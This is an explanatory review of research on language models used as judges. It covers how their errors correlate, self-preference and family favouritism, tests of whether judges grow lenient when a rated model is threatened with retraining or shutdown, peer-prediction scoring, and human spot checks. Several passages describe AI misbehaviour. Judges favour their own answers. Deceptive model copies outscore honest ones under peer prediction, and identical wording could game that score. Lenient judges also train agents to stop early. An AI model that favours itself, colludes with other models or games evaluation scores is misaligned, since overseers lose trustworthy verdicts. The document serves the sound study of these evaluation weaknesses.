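An organiser who uses AI judges chooses every judge and can record every verdict, so fake accounts aren't a problem. But the judges can still agree for reasons that have little to do with which answer is better. They may make the same mistake, favour answers written by themselves or by a related model, or deliberately support one another, and all of these look like consensus in the scores.

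Researchers can distinguish shared error, favouritism and coordination among AI judges by changing the evaluation conditions. Shared error should remain no matter who wrote the answer. Favouritism should change when an unrelated model judges the same answers. Coordination should depend on what judges know about each other or about the consequences of a low score. The evidence is strong for shared error, mixed for favouritism and very thin for coordination.

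### How many judges a panel is worth

If judges made mistakes independently, a large panel would nearly always be right even if each member were mediocre. In practice their mistakes overlap, and a formula from survey statistics shows how much this costs. When the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.6 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.6), or about 1.6. More judges of the same kind would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

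Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each of the 1,000 questions, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

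The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but made their mistakes independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 questions, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

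Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli got a similar result, a panel equivalent to 2.0 judges, on RewardBench, a benchmark where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers and the right choice is clearer.

Better models don't seem to prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small models that anyone can download with leading models from different companies. The leading models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation when three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

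| Judges | Task | Error correlation | Worth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers | Relation between two sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Five small models, with two prompts each | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

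A correlation of 0.56 between two judges' errors has a large effect when errors are rare. If each judge is wrong on 8% of items, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% with that correlation.

Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose judges are wrong about 5% of items, independently of one another, and the key is wrong about 3%. Every judge who answers those 3% correctly is then marked wrong, which by itself produces a measured correlation of about 0.33. The true correlation for the three leading models could be well below 0.56, although a few errors in the key are unlikely to explain all of it.

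*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and neither company has publicly described a connection that would explain the overlap.

A vote can't recover an answer that most of the panel gets wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but nothing in the votes showed which one.

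Shared errors also make small differences look more certain than they are. If ten judges each compare two systems on 100 prompts, a developer might treat the result as 1,000 separate votes. When Hossain and colleagues treated votes as separate in one category of RewardBench, 79% of their simulated comparisons found a statistically significant difference, compared with 52% when they counted each prompt once. The two methods differed much less in other categories, such as mathematics.

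### Errors that all point the same way

For training, the direction of a shared error matters as much as its size. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but the model learns from consistent ones. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success, which made up two thirds of all errors.

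An agent trained on such verdicts gets full marks for stopping early, so training makes it stop early more often. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes this argument about judges of code, which tend to reward tidy formatting and helpful comments but miss faults that appear only when the program runs. This can happen without the judges knowing about each other or the agent intending to deceive anyone.

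### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge that often prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule this out by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

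Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models. It saw every pair twice, in both orders, so that a habit of choosing whichever answer came first wouldn't count as a preference. The measure of bias is

β = P(own answer wins in both orders) − P(a designated answer from another model wins in both orders)

The second probability comes from comparisons between two other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of comparisons and the designated answer in 43.4%, so its β was 0.307, the highest in the study. Eight models clearly favoured themselves, and three had a β close to zero.

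The other nine were biased against their own answers, most strongly Claude Sonnet 4.5 at −0.229. Llama 3.2 3B was one of the models that scored near zero, but its score doesn't show impartiality, because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders and so had little opportunity to show a preference.

Yang and colleagues found that more capable models often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes more. But one of the most capable models in the study was also the most biased against itself, so these results don't quite support the claim in the headline of Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) that smarter models are not fairer judges of their own work. An organiser would have to test each judge instead of guessing its bias from its general ability.

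The method also has two weaknesses. First, two AI judges decide which answers are of equal quality, and they may share errors. Three human experts agreed with the classification in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. Second, the baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences. In the baseline, either answer in a pair from other models can be the designated one, so a preference for long answers cancels out. If the judge also writes long answers, that preference still raises the first probability. A positive β therefore shows that a model's own answers do unusually well when it is the judge, but not that it recognises them.

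*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead uses a stand-in model of similar ability for comparison, because a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer out of confusion, whoever wrote it. On a set of mathematics problems, adjusting for this removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average, although Qwen2.5-72B still showed a bias of 20 percentage points, down from 54. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only 4 of the 11 models had no significant self-preference after the adjustment. Confusion therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent favouritism.

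### Names and writing style

A judge could favour its own answers because someone tells it who wrote them, or because of how they read. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolated the first possibility by having judges score selections that models had made in a task with no correct answer, which avoided the differences in style and quality found in ordinary text. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. When the selections were labelled, the judges gave higher scores to those marked "self" and lower scores to those marked "other", even if the labels were false.

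*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and rank all eight answers. Every judge favoured its own model's answers, including two Qwen models whose answers came last in the combined rankings. Knowing who wrote an answer didn't explain the bias, nor did the answer's quality or position.

The two results fit together if names and style both matter. A written medical answer contains many clues about its author, unlike a bare selection, which contains almost none. Tech Times describes a likely mechanism for the effect of style. A language model's own wording is highly predictable to it, and it tends to give predictable text better marks. This would produce favouritism without self-recognition or loyalty.

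The same mechanism can favour related models. Developers often train new models on text that stronger models wrote, and the new models pick up some of the stronger models' habits. If one of those stronger models later acts as a judge, it may reward the habits it passed on. Researchers call this preference leakage. It can occur when the judge is the model that wrote the training data, when one of the two descends from the other, or when both belong to the same family.

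A small company might train its chatbot on answers from GPT and then report that a GPT judge prefers it to a rival's. No GPT model has judged its own answers, so a rule against self-judging wouldn't catch this. Outsiders usually can't check for it either, because most developers don't disclose where their training data comes from.

Favouritism within a model family is easier to observe. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and found that in 9 of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the related model. This suggests that belonging to the same family makes favouritism more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

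### Do judges go easy on a model under threat?

To coordinate deliberately, a judge would have to change its verdict because of what that verdict does for another model, not just share a taste with other judges. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verdict's consequences influence the judge. They collected 1,520 answers, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, and had Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 judge each one safe or unsafe.

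Each judge saw every answer under four conditions. In one, its instructions did not mention consequences. In the other three, they said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of people.

Across the two safety benchmarks, the judges' verdicts became more lenient in 46 of 72 comparisons, stricter in 16 and no different in 10. The paper's summary gives the average fall in "unsafe" verdicts as 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but its detailed results average 2.2 points for retraining, 1.3 for shutdown and 1.2 for wider use. The largest fall the researchers highlight was on one set of borderline answers, where DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% unsafe with no mention of consequences and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wider use.

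The experiment is weak evidence that the judges were protecting other models. If they had been, the threat of shutdown should have had a larger effect than the threat of retraining, and it didn't. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any talk of high stakes makes these models avoid conflict. The experiment also had no condition with extra instructions that didn't mention consequences, so part of the effect may come from the longer prompt.

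The researchers also searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning traces for any mention of the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading the reasoning doesn't reveal the bias. However, the search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which should have turned up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The count of zero may therefore mean that the search didn't work.

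The judges in this experiment couldn't communicate, had no history with the models they rated and gained nothing by being lenient, so the experiment doesn't test whether judges would return favours. The AI reviewers in Zhou and colleagues' conference simulation coordinated, but only because they were prompted to. Neither experiment measures how often AI judges would collude without being told to.

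Judges may not need to communicate to act together. Copies of one model that get the same instructions will usually respond in the same way. If one copy grades an answer leniently, the others probably will too, and a search for messages between them would find nothing.

### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, could also replace the AI judge's verdict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model by how much its answer helps an "expert" model predict what other models will answer. The expert can be small and doesn't have to know the right answer. For model s, the score is

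the sum over t and j of [log Pj(At | As) − log Pj(At)]

where:

- As is the answer of the model that receives the score;
- At is the answer of another participating model;
- Pj(At) is the probability that expert j gives to At before reading As;
- Pj(At | As) is the probability that it gives after reading As.

Suppose an expert gives the other model's answer a 20% probability at first and 50% after reading A's answer. A's score is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If A's answer is misleading and the probability falls to 10%, A's score is log(0.1/0.2), or about −0.69. Experts are scored on the accuracy of their own forecasts, so they also do best by being honest.

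Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. In the first, all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers relate. Honesty by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The second theorem allows models to have different beliefs, provided that these come from the same overall distribution and don't differ without limit. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

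16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + a/δ)

Here I bounds how much one answer can reveal about another, L bounds how far the models' beliefs differ, a is the number of possible answers, ε is the most a model can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I + L = 2, a = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Most of the experiments used only a few of each, so they give better evidence than the theorem does of how the method works at a practical size.

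In the main training experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used peer prediction scores to pick a better and a worse answer from several, and trained the model on 120,000 such pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the only expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

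A separate test measured how well the scores distinguished honest models from deceptive ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert relies on other models' answers. A strong expert can often work out the answer alone, so another model's answer barely changes its forecast. A weak expert depends on that answer, so its forecast improves more when the answer is honest and suffers more when it is misleading.

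However, a weak expert can't generally replace a good judge. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 for peer prediction with its best expert, a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.24 for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction's correlation was −0.16, meaning correct answers tended to score slightly lower than incorrect ones.

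Results also differed greatly by subject. When the researchers averaged scores within each area, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction would be most useful for questions without an answer key, but the correlation was highest in mathematics, where answers are relatively easy to check.

### What happens if the models coordinate

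The theorems cover a model that lies while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues say the theorems don't cover collusion, but they ran a small test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, instructing one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better.

A much smaller expert with 360 million parameters did better. It still favoured honest copies when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. In another comparison, the researchers changed one copy's answers from honest to deceptive and kept the other copies' answers the same. With the small expert, the honest answers scored higher on average in all these groups.

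The deceptive copies had the same instructions but no shared plan, so this was a fairly mild form of collusion. Participants who could agree on their exact wording would be harder to stop. If two models submit the same 500-word answer, each answer makes the other very easy to predict, and both could score far higher than two honest answers that make the same point in different words.

Copies of one model might write similar answers without planning to. To test whether the method only rewards similarity, the researchers also used participants from different model families and groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Small experts again detected deception better than large ones. This makes similarity a less likely explanation for the main results, but it doesn't rule out participants choosing a code to exploit the score.

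As with human raters, peer prediction also rewards honest mistakes that participants share. If models that miss a question usually choose the same wrong option, as they did on Colombian law, the score can't be expected to correct them.

### Panels from different developers

Choosing judges from several companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's study, the average correlation between judges from different developers was 0.39, and pairs from the same developer were only about 0.05 higher. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. A panel of seven judges, one from each developer, was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also found that company made almost no difference among leading models, with a correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family.

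Mixing strong judges with weak ones worked better. The average correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the verdicts didn't always improve, because independent errors help less if the extra judges make many more of them. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

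More sophisticated ways of combining the votes don't help much either. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight and estimating each judge's typical mistakes. The best stable method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors.

Drawing judges from different developers helps more against favouritism. An organiser can bar each model from judging its own answers and those of known relatives, much as an impartial mechanism stops contestants from voting in their own contest. If the organiser instead puts every model on the panel and each judge favours its own family, the biases may roughly cancel for developers with a judge, but a newcomer without one loses votes in every comparison. Barring relatives avoids this as long as the organiser can tell which models are related, which preference leakage makes hard.

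### Hiding authorship and other context

Removing names is easy and stops judges from reacting to labels, but the medical results suggest that much of the bias from style remains. An organiser could have another model rewrite all the answers in a common style, as Lu and colleagues did with written reviews. But that model might add its own style to the answers, and for some questions style is part of what people want to judge.

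Yang and colleagues instead had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those five choices decided the winner. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average in the most biased models. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat with a β of about 0.21.

Organisers should also hide the other judges' opinions and any consequences of the score. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), a model answered a question, read what six other people supposedly thought, and answered again. Six AI judges then rated its final answer with and without seeing those opinions. Seeing them changed the judges' ratings of the same answer, though not all in the same direction. Judges who discuss an answer before voting may therefore influence one another's ratings, in addition to making the errors they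 already share.

*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) applies several of these precautions to a group of models that set tasks, answer them and judge one another, while the researchers control what the models know about authorship. The paper presents this as a way to study bias in peer assessment, not as a replacement for human judgement.

### Human spot checks

People can catch errors that all the models share, and they aren't drawn to a particular model's wording in the same way. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine AI judges. The comparison somewhat favors people because the human majority also defined the correct answers, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

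Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted sample to estimate how accurate each judge is and which errors the panel shares. In their tests, they used 100 trusted labels to choose between majority voting and more specialised rules. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, they selected majority voting every time. The sample may therefore be more useful for showing when a panel is unreliable than for finding a better voting rule.

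To check an AI judge for favouritism, the organiser can compare how often it wrongly prefers its own family's answers with how often it makes the equivalent mistake about unrelated models. If both error rates were near 50%, the organiser would need roughly 400 human judgements for each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points. Fewer would be needed if errors were rarer. At $50 per expert judgement, 800 judgements would cost $40,000 for each AI judge.

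AI judges also can't replace most of the human labels in an evaluation when they assess models as capable as themselves. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that, in this case, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 expert labels without AI judges still needs at least 500 with them.

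People should record their own verdict before they see the AI judge's. Tech Times warns that human supervisors tend to defer to automated judgements, in which case their review would not be an independent check. Giving judges an answer key can help where one exists. In Guerra and colleagues' tests, judges gave high ratings to 73.3% of answers known to be correct, and to 97.5% when they could see the right answer. But someone still has to establish that answer without relying on the panel.
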